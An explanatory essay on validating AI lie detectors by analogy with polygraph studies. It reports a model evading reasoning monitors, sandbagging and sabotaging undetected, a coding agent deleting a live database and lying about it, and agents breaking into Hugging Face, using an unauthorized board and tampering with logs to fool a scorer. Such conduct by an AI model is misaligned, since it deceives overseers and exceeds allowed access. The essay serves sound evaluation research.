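The share of deceptive transcripts that state an intent to deceive varies between models, and recent evidence suggests it may be falling. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. OpenAI's more detailed system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

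According to system card passages in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI left its model Astra's behaviour alone in some tests and gave it an incentive to evade monitoring in others. When pushed to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from the tests with an incentive, so that evidence doesn't show how often Astra would try to evade a monitor without being told to.

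OpenAI also looked for steganography, where a model hides a message inside apparently unrelated text, and found no evidence of it. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Those tasks would still include telling many ordinary lies.

A fall in monitorability would be hard to notice in a study that labels transcripts from reasoning text. Suppose a new model is deceptive in 1,000 transcripts, as before, but states its intent in only 300 of them. If the first detector still catches 95% of those and 40% of the other 700, its true sensitivity drops from 73% to 57%, but its measured sensitivity stays at 95%. The number of transcripts labelled deceptive falls from 600 to 300, so the new model would also appear to deceive half as often.

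In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and its other alignment tests support that conclusion. But if the monitor relied partly on reasoning text, Astra's less revealing reasoning could explain some of the difference. Checking this would require comparing the two models on misbehaviour that leaves evidence outside the reasoning text.

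Changes in model architecture could make reasoning text even less useful. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, letting the model do more computation without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), this alarmed several safety experts, who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

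### Training a model to confess

If a model's reasoning doesn't reveal a lie, researchers can ask the model about it. Smith and colleagues cite the 2023 study by Pacchiardi and colleagues as an example of following a suspicious answer with questions such as "did you just lie?" But the model can lie again. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites earlier tests in which OpenAI's o1 usually kept denying a harmful action, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, when asked about it.

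Li and colleagues tried to make confessions more reliable by training GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors. They used each of 385 school-level questions in two short conversations, with the model answering correctly in one and falsely in the other. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. None of these 770 conversations concerned secrets or hidden aims.

Li and colleagues then gave the model four long tasks with a hidden objective. In one, the prompt instructed it to book conference visitors only on American Airlines flights, even though this cost far more, and to keep that instruction confidential. In control runs, the model received only the ordinary task. The researchers collected 20 transcripts of each kind per task and asked the model each of their questions ten times per transcript.

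When asked directly, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective without the extra training, but almost always did with it. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. In the control runs, it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time.

Training on school questions had a strikingly large effect on these much longer tasks. The model was less forthcoming about what its secret objective was. Li and colleagues split each objective into three details, and over several questions the model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task. On three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when they also gave it an innocent cover story to use.

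Starting with a multiple-choice question worked better than asking openly what the secret objective was, and the open question led to more denials. Asking whether the model had done anything harmful was the least effective approach, partly because some objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, were not obviously harmful.

### What the confessions establish

Li and colleagues know which confessions are true because they wrote the hidden objectives into the prompts. Their label records whether the model received a secret instruction, not whether the model followed it. The model completed the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. If a model secretly told to book more expensive flights tried, failed, and then admitted to the instruction, its confession still counted as correct. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to disclose an instruction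 it was told to hide, but weaker evidence that it will admit to something it did.

The model could also read the secret in its prompt while answering questions about it. A model that acquires an aim in training has no such text to read and may be unable to describe the aim. Wang and colleagues worried that this was true of the model from the auditing game. Confession training might fail on trained-in secrets, as Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe did.

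A model can also admit that an answer was false without having lied. Suppose it says the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067 and then, when asked, says this was false. It may have known the correct date all along, or it may have noticed the mistake only when it checked its answer. The training rewards the same reply in both cases. To use such replies as labels for lies, researchers would need separate evidence that the model knew its answer was false when it gave it.

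Even a 1% rate of false confessions could cause trouble outside the laboratory, where hidden objectives may be rare, as lies are in employee screening. If 100 of 100,000 agents have a hidden objective and 98 of them confess, a 1% rate among the other agents would produce 999 false confessions. The rate might be higher than in the control runs, where the model had nothing to hide, because many commercial prompts contain harmless confidential instructions, such as not mentioning an unreleased product. A useful test would check whether the model describes these instructions as sinister.

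### How AI confessions differ from police confessions

Police mostly interrogate people who fail the polygraph, so guilty people who pass seldom confess. This is the main source of selection bias in polygraph studies. Researchers can avoid it with AI models by questioning the model after every answer, regardless of the detector's result.

Even when everyone is questioned, another source of error may remain. As with belief checks, the lies that are easiest to detect could also be the ones the model most readily admits. If a detector catches 600 of 1,000 lies, and the model confesses to 90% of those and 60% of the rest, sensitivity measured on the confessed lies will be 69% instead of the true 60%. This is much smaller than the error possible in polygraph studies.

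Researchers can also restart a model from the same point and question it again, as Li and colleagues did ten times per transcript. A human suspect would remember the earlier questions and might be tired or frightened by the tenth. If a model confesses in nine runs out of ten, the confession doesn't depend on a random choice of words. But repetition can't correct a consistent error, because a model that wrongly believes it broke a rule may say so every time.

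Some innocent suspects confess after the police tell them they failed a polygraph. A model that tends to agree with users might likewise admit to a lie it hadn't told if a researcher said that a detector had caught it lying. A label based on that confession would then come partly from the detector being evaluated. Researchers can avoid this by asking the same neutral question after every answer and never mentioning the detector's result.

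Developers can decide what a model learns to confess, which creates a problem with no close equivalent in police work. Suppose a detector flags 100 replies, of which 70 are lies, and misses 30 other lies. The developers then train the model to confess to the kind of reply that the detector flags. If the training works perfectly, the model will confess to all the flagged replies and no others. A study that used these confessions as labels would find that the detector made no mistakes, although it missed 30% of the lies and 30% of its flags were wrong. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model on questions with known answers.

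Li and colleagues counted the details that the model revealed, much as detectives check a confession for facts that only the culprit would know. In real use, investigators would not have the secret instruction to compare with the confession, but they could check the confession against the model's actions. For example, a model that confesses to favouring one airline should have booked an unusual number of flights with it.

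### What an action log proves

The systems that run AI agents usually log each command an agent gives to a software tool, along with the result. Suppose an agent reports that it ran a set of tests and they all passed, but the log has no record of it running them. If the log is complete, the report is false, whatever the agent says later. The log resembles the forensic evidence in the Army polygraph files, such as a urine test that contradicts a suspect's denial.

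In the Army case, the urine test also comes close to proving a lie, because someone who took a drug normally remembers doing so. An agent's log is weaker evidence of what the agent knew. The evidence of deception in the table below gets stronger with each row, but another explanation remains possible.

| What the log shows | What this adds | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never ran the tests | The report is false | It ends every job with the same cheerful summary |
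| It ran them and they failed | It received the correct information | It lost track of the result during a long task |
| It looked up the failures just before writing the report | It had the information at the right time | It judged them irrelevant and summarised carelessly |
| It also deleted the record of the failures | It acted as if it wanted to hide them | It routinely deletes temporary files |

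Smith and colleagues consider an action that contradicts a statement to be the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent, and suggest that agents may therefore be better subjects than chatbots. But they warn that deception can be harder to label in real tasks than in constructed tests, because it has more possible explanations. For example, training may have rewarded an agent for sounding successful, so its false report could be conditioned deception, like the wrong answers given to Alice.

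Li and colleagues cite a news report that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database and then lied about it when the user asked. A log could prove that the agent deleted the database and that its answer was false. To call the answer a lie, investigators would also need evidence that the agent still had a record of the deletion or otherwise knew about it when it answered.

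Logs also provide labels only for claims that someone can check against them. A log can show that an agent did not run a test it claimed to have run, but not whether it carefully considered several approaches. A test set built from logs will therefore contain many lies about actions and few about opinions or reasons, and a detector's accuracy may differ between these two kinds of lies.

Auditors can reintroduce verification bias if they use logs to check flagged reports more often than unflagged ones. Suppose a detector flags 600 of 1,000 false reports. If the auditors check every flagged report and a random 5% of the unflagged ones, they will confirm 600 false reports that the detector caught and about 20 that it missed. Counting these directly gives a sensitivity of 97%. Because the auditors know they checked one in 20 unflagged reports, they can correct this by counting each miss 20 times,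 which gives 400 misses and the correct sensitivity of 60%. Police files rarely permit this correction because nobody chose at random which suspects to investigate further.

### Motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described this as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. A month later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents instead seemed mainly to want information about how the benchmark scored them.

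The investigators had unusually extensive records. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

The agents' situation is one argument for METR's conclusion. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the code that the benchmark accepts as proof of success, so stolen answers would have been of limited use. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. An agent with these beliefs would have good reason to want to know how the scorer worked.

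METR also had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive that appeared in the agents' reasoning.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
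| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have received both of the first two tags, so the tags alone barely distinguish the two accounts. The AI analysts therefore also chose a main motive for each agent. They chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

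METR did not have time to inspect these classifications carefully, and it considers the two motives hard to separate. An agent might have wanted another agent's records to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer had graded it. If 20 of the 60 agents in the first group belonged in the second, the split would change from 60 and 30 to 40 and 50. Which motive was more common is therefore less certain than the finding that almost all of the agents were interested in the scorer.

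There is stronger evidence that the agents knew they were doing something unintended. METR found that they often said so in their reasoning, and found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

### How confident the investigators could be

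A counterfactual test, like the one for the model that misleads Alice, could have helped separate the two main motives. If the agents had learned that no scorer would read their transcripts, those interested only in the scorer should have lost interest in Hugging Face, while those looking for solutions should have continued. METR could not run such a test because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model responsible for about 95% of the attacking agents. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* listed this lack of access and the narrow scope among the investigation's main weaknesses.

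The choice of transcripts could also have biased the findings. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample might overstate how determined the agents were. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the main message board. To check this larger collection, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered agents that had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

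The most serious doubt is about the AI analysts. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not notice it lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

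In one transcript, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and described it as routine diagnostics. One AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action. A study that used either verdict as ground truth might have recorded a deliberate deception as harmless.

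Rare behaviour was especially hard to count. An automated search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results. METR checked these by hand and judged that only three to six were genuine, but it could not search the full set of over a thousand long transcripts by hand for cases the automated search had missed.

### Deceiving a scorer that did not exist

The incident is relevant to lie detection as well as to motive because the agents also planned to deceive. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and an earlier estimate with looser criteria was around 50%. In every case METR saw, the agents wanted to mislead the automated scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs of plans to mislead people.

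OpenAI had not set up any check of how agents obtained their codes, so the scorer they had in mind did not exist and nobody could have been deceived. This can still be strategic deception under Smith and colleagues' definition, which requires only an attempt to cause a false belief. A label based on whether anyone was misled would miss it.

METR could identify these plans because the agents wrote them down. The agents worked hard to disguise their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the models may not have learned to expect a scorer to judge their reasoning. A model that had learned this might have left similar action logs but much less evidence of why it acted.

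The logs were not entirely reliable. Some agents found a way to make the record show a different command or result from the real one, and METR saw clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, such as a command that should have printed one word but returned another. METR could not rule out subtler changes.

Some agents also edited or deleted logs stored in their own working environments. METR found no sign that they had changed past entries in the transcripts it studied, which OpenAI kept elsewhere. Anyone who uses logs as truth labels needs a copy the agent cannot alter and a second record of important actions from the systems the agent used. For example, if an agent says it sent a file, the receiving server's records can show whether the file arrived.

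## Estimating accuracy without knowing who lied

Outside the laboratory, truth labels are usually missing for some people and wrong for others. Statisticians can sometimes still estimate a test's accuracy. Each method relies on an assumption, for example that solved cases resemble unsolved ones, and researchers usually can't check it with the same data.

### Weighting the cases with a known answer

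In the invented example below, 1,000 people take a lie detector test. Researchers later establish the truth for half of those who failed, but for only one in 20 of those who passed.

| | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Known liars | 160 | 6 |
| Known truth-tellers | 40 | 24 |
| Truth unknown | 200 | 570 |
| Total | 400 | 600 |

Among the known cases, the test caught 160 of 166 liars, a sensitivity of 96%. This estimate is too high because the sample includes few of the people who passed.

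In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction for this kind of verification bias in medical tests, and the National Research Council cites their paper. The correction estimates the share of liars among the known cases with each test result, then applies that share to everyone who got that result. Here, 80% of the known cases who failed were liars, which implies 320 liars among all 400 people who failed. Of the known cases who passed, 20% were liars, which implies 120 liars among all 600 people who passed. The corrected sensitivity is 320/440, or 73%. Specificity rises from 38% to 86%.

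In general, if a share *F* of people fail, and liars make up a share *u* of the known cases who failed and *v* of the known cases who passed, then

corrected sensitivity = *Fu* / (*Fu* + (1 − *F*)*v*).

The result depends heavily on the 30 people who passed and are known to have lied or told the truth, since each of the six liars among them represents 20 people. Chance variation in that group alone could put the sensitivity anywhere from about 59% to 85%.

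The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, researchers are as likely to learn the truth about a liar as about a truth-teller. Choosing cases at random guarantees this, which is why the same weighting worked for auditors who checked a random 5% of unflagged AI reports. The assumption can also hold without random choice. For example, if detectives solve more burglaries than frauds, researchers can do the calculation separately for each crime.

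### Why confessions defeat the correction

A confession depends on guilt as well as on the test result. A guilty suspect who fails can settle her own case by confessing, but an innocent suspect who fails has to wait for someone else to confess. The next example has 500 guilty and 500 innocent suspects, and a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 80%.

| | Suspects | Share whose cases a confession settles | Settled cases |
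|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty, failed | 350 | 40% | 140 |
| Guilty, passed | 150 | 4% | 6 |
| Innocent, failed | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Innocent, passed | 400 | 20% | 80 |

The settled cases give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 94%. The correction lowers sensitivity only to 92% and raises specificity to 97%, further from its true value. Of the 145 settled suspects who failed, 140 (97%) were guilty. The correction applies that share to all 450 suspects who failed, although only 78% of them were guilty.

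A researcher who knew the four percentages in the table could correct the bias exactly. Police files don't contain them, because calculating them requires knowing who was guilty in the unsettled cases. At best, a researcher can try several plausible sets of percentages and report how much the accuracy estimate changes.

The correction does not help if the sample contains no guilty person who passed. In Murray's 552 criminal cases, 104 of the suspects who failed the test confessed, and none of those who passed did. The estimated share of guilty people among those who passed is therefore zero, and the corrected sensitivity is still 100%.

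### Best and worst cases

Researchers can avoid assumptions about the unknown cases by calculating the highest and lowest accuracy that the known cases allow. In the first example, 200 of the unknown people failed the test and 570 passed. Sensitivity is highest if all 200 were lying and all 570 were truthful, because the test then caught 360 of 366 liars, or 98%. It is lowest if the 200 were truthful and the 570 were lying, because the test then caught only 160 of 736, or 22%.

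The same calculation for Murray's cases gives a sensitivity between 26% and 100% and a specificity between 12% and 99%. These ranges are too wide to be useful estimates, and nobody thinks the worst case is likely, but they show how little Murray's solved cases establish on their own.

Information about the group as a whole can narrow the range, even if it doesn't identify any liars. Suppose the 1,000 people in the first example are employees who all denied using a drug, and anonymous urine samples show that 250 of them had used it. At least 160 of these 250 liars failed and at least six passed, so sensitivity must be between 64% and 98%. Specificity must be between 68% and 79%, compared with the original 9% to 94%.

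The urine samples also provide a check on the Begg and Greenes correction. Its estimate of 73% implied 440 liars. If there were only 250, the cases with a known answer were not typical of the rest.

### When some of the labels are wrong

Filling in missing labels doesn't help if the labels contain mistakes. Suppose an AI model writes 20,000 replies, of which 10% are lies. A language model judge labels every reply and correctly labels 90% of the lies and 95% of the honest replies. Researchers then use the judge's labels to test a detector that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently of the judge.

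| | Lies | Honest replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Labelled as lies by the judge | 1,800 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Labelled as lies and flagged by the detector | 1,620 | 45 | 1,665 |

The detector flags 1,665 of the 2,700 labelled lies, so its measured sensitivity is 62% instead of 90%. Most of the shortfall comes from the 900 honest replies that the judge mislabelled. Even a flawless detector would score only 67%. The shortfall is smaller when lies are common. If half the replies were lies, measured sensitivity would be 86%.

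Researchers who know the judge's error rates can estimate the number of lies from its labels. If *L* of the 20,000 replies are lies, the judge should label 0.9*L* + 0.05(20,000 − *L*) replies as lies. It labelled 2,700, which gives *L* = 2,000. The detector also flagged 2,700 replies, and the judge labelled 1,665 of these as lies. The same calculation gives 1,800 lies among the flagged replies, so the corrected sensitivity is 1,800/2,000, or 90%.

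But small mistakes about the judge's error rates can change the estimate a lot. If the researchers thought the judge mislabelled 3% of honest replies instead of 5%, they would estimate a sensitivity of 75%. To measure those error rates, they would need a sample of replies with reliable labels, and human checkers can also be wrong about what a model believed.

The correction also assumes that the judge and the detector make mistakes independently. They may not if, for example, both react to words such as "confidential". The next table holds each error rate fixed and changes only how many mistakes the two share.

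| Share of each one's mistakes that the other also makes | Measured sensitivity | After correcting for the judge's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| What chance would produce | 62% | 90% |
| 15% | 65% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 119% |
| 100% | 100% | 151% |

Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so researchers would at least know from the last two rows that an assumption had failed. They would have no such clue from the 96%, which looks plausible. Without the correction, the measured figure can be too low or too high, depending on how much the mistakes overlap. This matters for probes like Luikham's, which may have learned some of the mistakes of the judge that labelled its training data.

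### Pairs in which exactly one person is lying

In some cases, we know how many people are lying but not who. Suppose a woman says she lent a man $5,000 in cash, and he says she never gave him any money. Unless one of them has a very bad memory, exactly one is lying. If many such pairs take a polygraph test, the pattern of their results contains information about the test's accuracy, even if nobody learns who lied.

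Let *a* be the chance that the test is right about either person, and suppose its errors are independent. The two people get opposite verdicts if the test is right about both, which has probability *a*², or wrong about both, which has probability (1 − *a*)². The share of pairs with opposite verdicts is therefore

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If 82% of pairs get opposite verdicts, the test's accuracy, *a*, is either 90% or 10%, because a test that was wrong 90% of the time would produce just as many opposite verdicts. Researchers therefore have to assume that the test does better than chance, which laboratory evidence supports for the polygraph. They also need many pairs, because with only 50, an opposite-verdict rate of 82% is compatible with an accuracy of about 82% to 96%.

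In 2013, Ginton, a former head of the Israel Police's polygraph section, published an estimate based on pairs of this kind from criminal cases. He put sensitivity at 94% and specificity at 83.5%, leaving out the 20% of cases with inconclusive results. When he forced a verdict in every case, the test was right about 80% of both the guilty and the innocent. Ginton wrote in *Thoughts on the Inconclusive Zone in Comparison Question Test (CQT)* (2022) that whether a 20% error rate is good enough for making decisions is a matter of policy.

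Pairs of one liar and one truth-teller can provide separate accuracy figures for each group because the test can give both people the same verdict in two ways. If the test has sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*, both fail with probability *s*(1 − *t*), when it is right about the liar but wrong about the truth-teller, and both pass with probability (1 − *s*)*t*, when the reverse is true. Under Ginton's estimates, both people would fail in about 16 pairs in 100, both would pass in five, and the two would get opposite verdicts in 79. Solving for *s* and *t* from these proportions gives either his two accuracy figures or a mirror-image solution in which the test does worse than chance.

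This method avoids the main problem with confession studies. A guilty person who passes and never confesses stays in the sample, and the result counts against the test. But it covers only disputes in which both sides took a test, so its estimates may not apply to a suspect whom nobody directly contradicts.

### Using pairs in court

In *He Said/She Said*, Marin (2000) had earlier proposed a way to use polygraph evidence in court, partly because prosecutors relied on dubious testimony from police and informants. The American Polygraph Association (2005) later published Krapohl's decision rules for paired testing as the "Marin Protocol".

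Paired testing in court reverses Ginton's problem. Instead of using many pairs to estimate the test's accuracy, a court would use the test's accuracy to decide which of two witnesses to believe. If one passes and the other fails, the chance that both verdicts are right is

*a*² / (*a*² + (1 − *a*)²).

If exactly one of two witnesses is lying and the test gives them opposite verdicts, the chance that both verdicts are right is about 99% for a test that is right 90% of the time, and 94% for one that is right 80% of the time. Opposite verdicts are more convincing than a single verdict because the test would have to make two mistakes to mix up the witnesses. But for a test no better than a coin flip, the chance is 50%, so opposite verdicts mean little unless the court already has a good estimate of the test's accuracy. The calculation also assumes that the test's errors on the two witnesses are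 independent.

### When the two results depend on each other

An examiner who tests both people may expect the second to pass because the first failed. Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar showed in 1994 that expectations can shift how examiners score ambiguous charts. Ginton also writes that an examiner's prior information about guilt can influence the examinee's reactions. He writes that repeating the questions reduces random errors but not systematic ones like this.

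The table shows what happens to the equal-accuracy formula when its assumptions fail. All the figures are invented.

| What happens | True accuracy | Pairs with opposite verdicts | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Both people are lying in a tenth of the pairs | 90% | 76% | 86% |
| The test is perfect in half the pairs and a coin flip in the rest | 75% | 75% | 85% |
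| The test is a coin flip, but in half the pairs the examiner gives the second person the opposite verdict to the first | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| The test always fails the accused and passes the accuser, and the accused is lying in 60% of pairs | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most worrying, because a worthless test appears to be 85% accurate. Using two examiners who don't know each other's results would remove that source of error. It would not fix the problem in the last row, where the test responds to being accused rather than to lying. To check for that, researchers could compare how often accusers and accused people fail, but they would still need an estimate of how often each group lies.

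The third row shows that the estimate can be too high even if the examiners do nothing wrong, because some cases are harder than others for both people. In a 2017 article in the American Polygraph Association's journal, Ginton discussed an Israeli police study by Sterzer and Elaad that may illustrate this. With no inconclusive results allowed, 23% of innocent suspects in minor crimes failed the test, compared with 43% in severe ones. Ginton argued that much of the gap came from a change in how examiners ran and scored tests in 1979. In tests from the 1980s, the rates were 18.5% and 31.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the variation, whether it came from the severity of the crime or the examiners' methods.

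Iacono and Ben-Shakhar praised the idea behind Ginton's method in their 2019 review but rejected his results as evidence for the polygraph's accuracy. Ginton accuses them of relying on unrealistic speculation and misunderstanding his data in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique* (2020). The method improves on counting confessions because researchers can plan for its assumptions. A future study could assign separate examiners, keep each one's results from the other, and record every pair in advance. It is much harder to establish that the two results were independent in old police cases.

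### A statement and its negation

AI researchers have used a similar constraint to look for a model's beliefs without truth labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a probe's truth scores for the two should add up to 1. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues trained probes to satisfy this condition.

They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and recorded the model's activations for both. They then adjusted the activations so that the probe could not simply recognise the word "yes" or "no". If *p* is the probe's score for the first statement and *q* its score for the second, training minimised

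(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1. The second penalises scoring both statements 0.5, which does not distinguish between them. The resulting probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, although the researchers trained the probes without labelling which statements were true.

As with the pairs of people, there is a mirror-image solution. A probe that scores every false statement 1 and every true statement 0 satisfies the condition just as well, so researchers need another way to decide which end of the scale means "true".

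The more serious difficulty is that properties other than truth can also distinguish the two statements in each pair. If a user has an opinion on every question, exactly one statement in each pair agrees with the user. A probe that detected this agreement would be perfectly consistent, and if the user were right about 80% of the questions, it would appear to detect truth with 80% accuracy. Similarly, a polygraph that always failed the accused would appear accurate if most of the accused were lying.

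Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that a probe can satisfy the condition by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, even an arbitrary one. In their experiments, adding a fictional person's opinion to the prompts could lead the method to find that opinion instead of the right answer. Researchers can rule out a particular substitute for the truth by testing the probe on questions where the two differ, but they need truth labels for those questions.

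### Combining several imperfect tests

Latent class analysis estimates the error rates of several tests when none of them can be checked against the truth. It assumes that each case belongs to one of two hidden classes, such as lies and honest replies, and finds the error rates that best explain how often the tests agree. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two groups with different proportions of positive cases.

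In the invented example below, a probe and a judge each assess 2,000 replies from each of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the reply | 565 | 121 |
| Only the probe flags it | 335 | 219 |
| Only the judge flags it | 185 | 109 |
| Neither flags it | 915 | 1,551 |

The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of lies for each model. The table also provides six independent counts, three per column, since the fourth count in each column follows from the total. Solving for the unknowns shows that 50% of Model A's replies and 10% of Model B's are lies. The probe has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the judge has 70% and 95%. Only these values and the usual mirror image reproduce the table exactly.

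This method requires two strong assumptions. The first is that each test has the same error rates for both models, which would be false if Model B's lies were subtler. The second is that the tests' errors are independent among lies and, separately, among honest replies, so that a mistake by one test doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. With three tests, researchers need replies from only one model, but the errors must still be independent. With more tests, researchers can allow for some shared errors, though different assumptions about which tests share them can fit the same counts and give different accuracy figures.

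Medical and veterinary researchers often use this approach, but it has no well-known application to the polygraph. One obstacle is finding a second test whose errors are independent of the polygraph's. Having two people score the same chart doesn't solve this, because both can mistake a truthful person's chart for a liar's, and the analysis would count their agreement as evidence of a lie.

Testing people twice has a similar problem. In a study published by the American Polygraph Association (2000), Yankee and Grimsley tested 72 students about a mock theft on two consecutive days. Excluding inconclusive results, 94% of the verdicts were right on the first day and 88% on the second. But for latent class analysis, it matters more how often the same person gets the wrong verdict both times. Someone who reacts strongly to any accusation may fail every test, and the National Research Council points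 out that a highly reliable test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing.

Latent class models are more familiar in machine learning, where researchers use one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to combine labels from several annotators. This model has no well-known use in measuring the accuracy of AI lie detectors, but it may suit them better than it suits the polygraph. Researchers could combine a probe that reads activations, a judge that reads only the text, and a check of the agent's action log. Because these use different evidence, they should be less likely to make the same mistakes than three judges reading the same transcript.

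Latent class analysis would still overestimate a test's sensitivity if some lies escaped every test. Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies, and all three tests flag 300 of them no more often than they flag honest replies. The analysis would put those 300 in the honest class. If the probe catches 90% of the other 700 lies and flags 2% of honest replies, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, although it catches only about 64% of all the lies.
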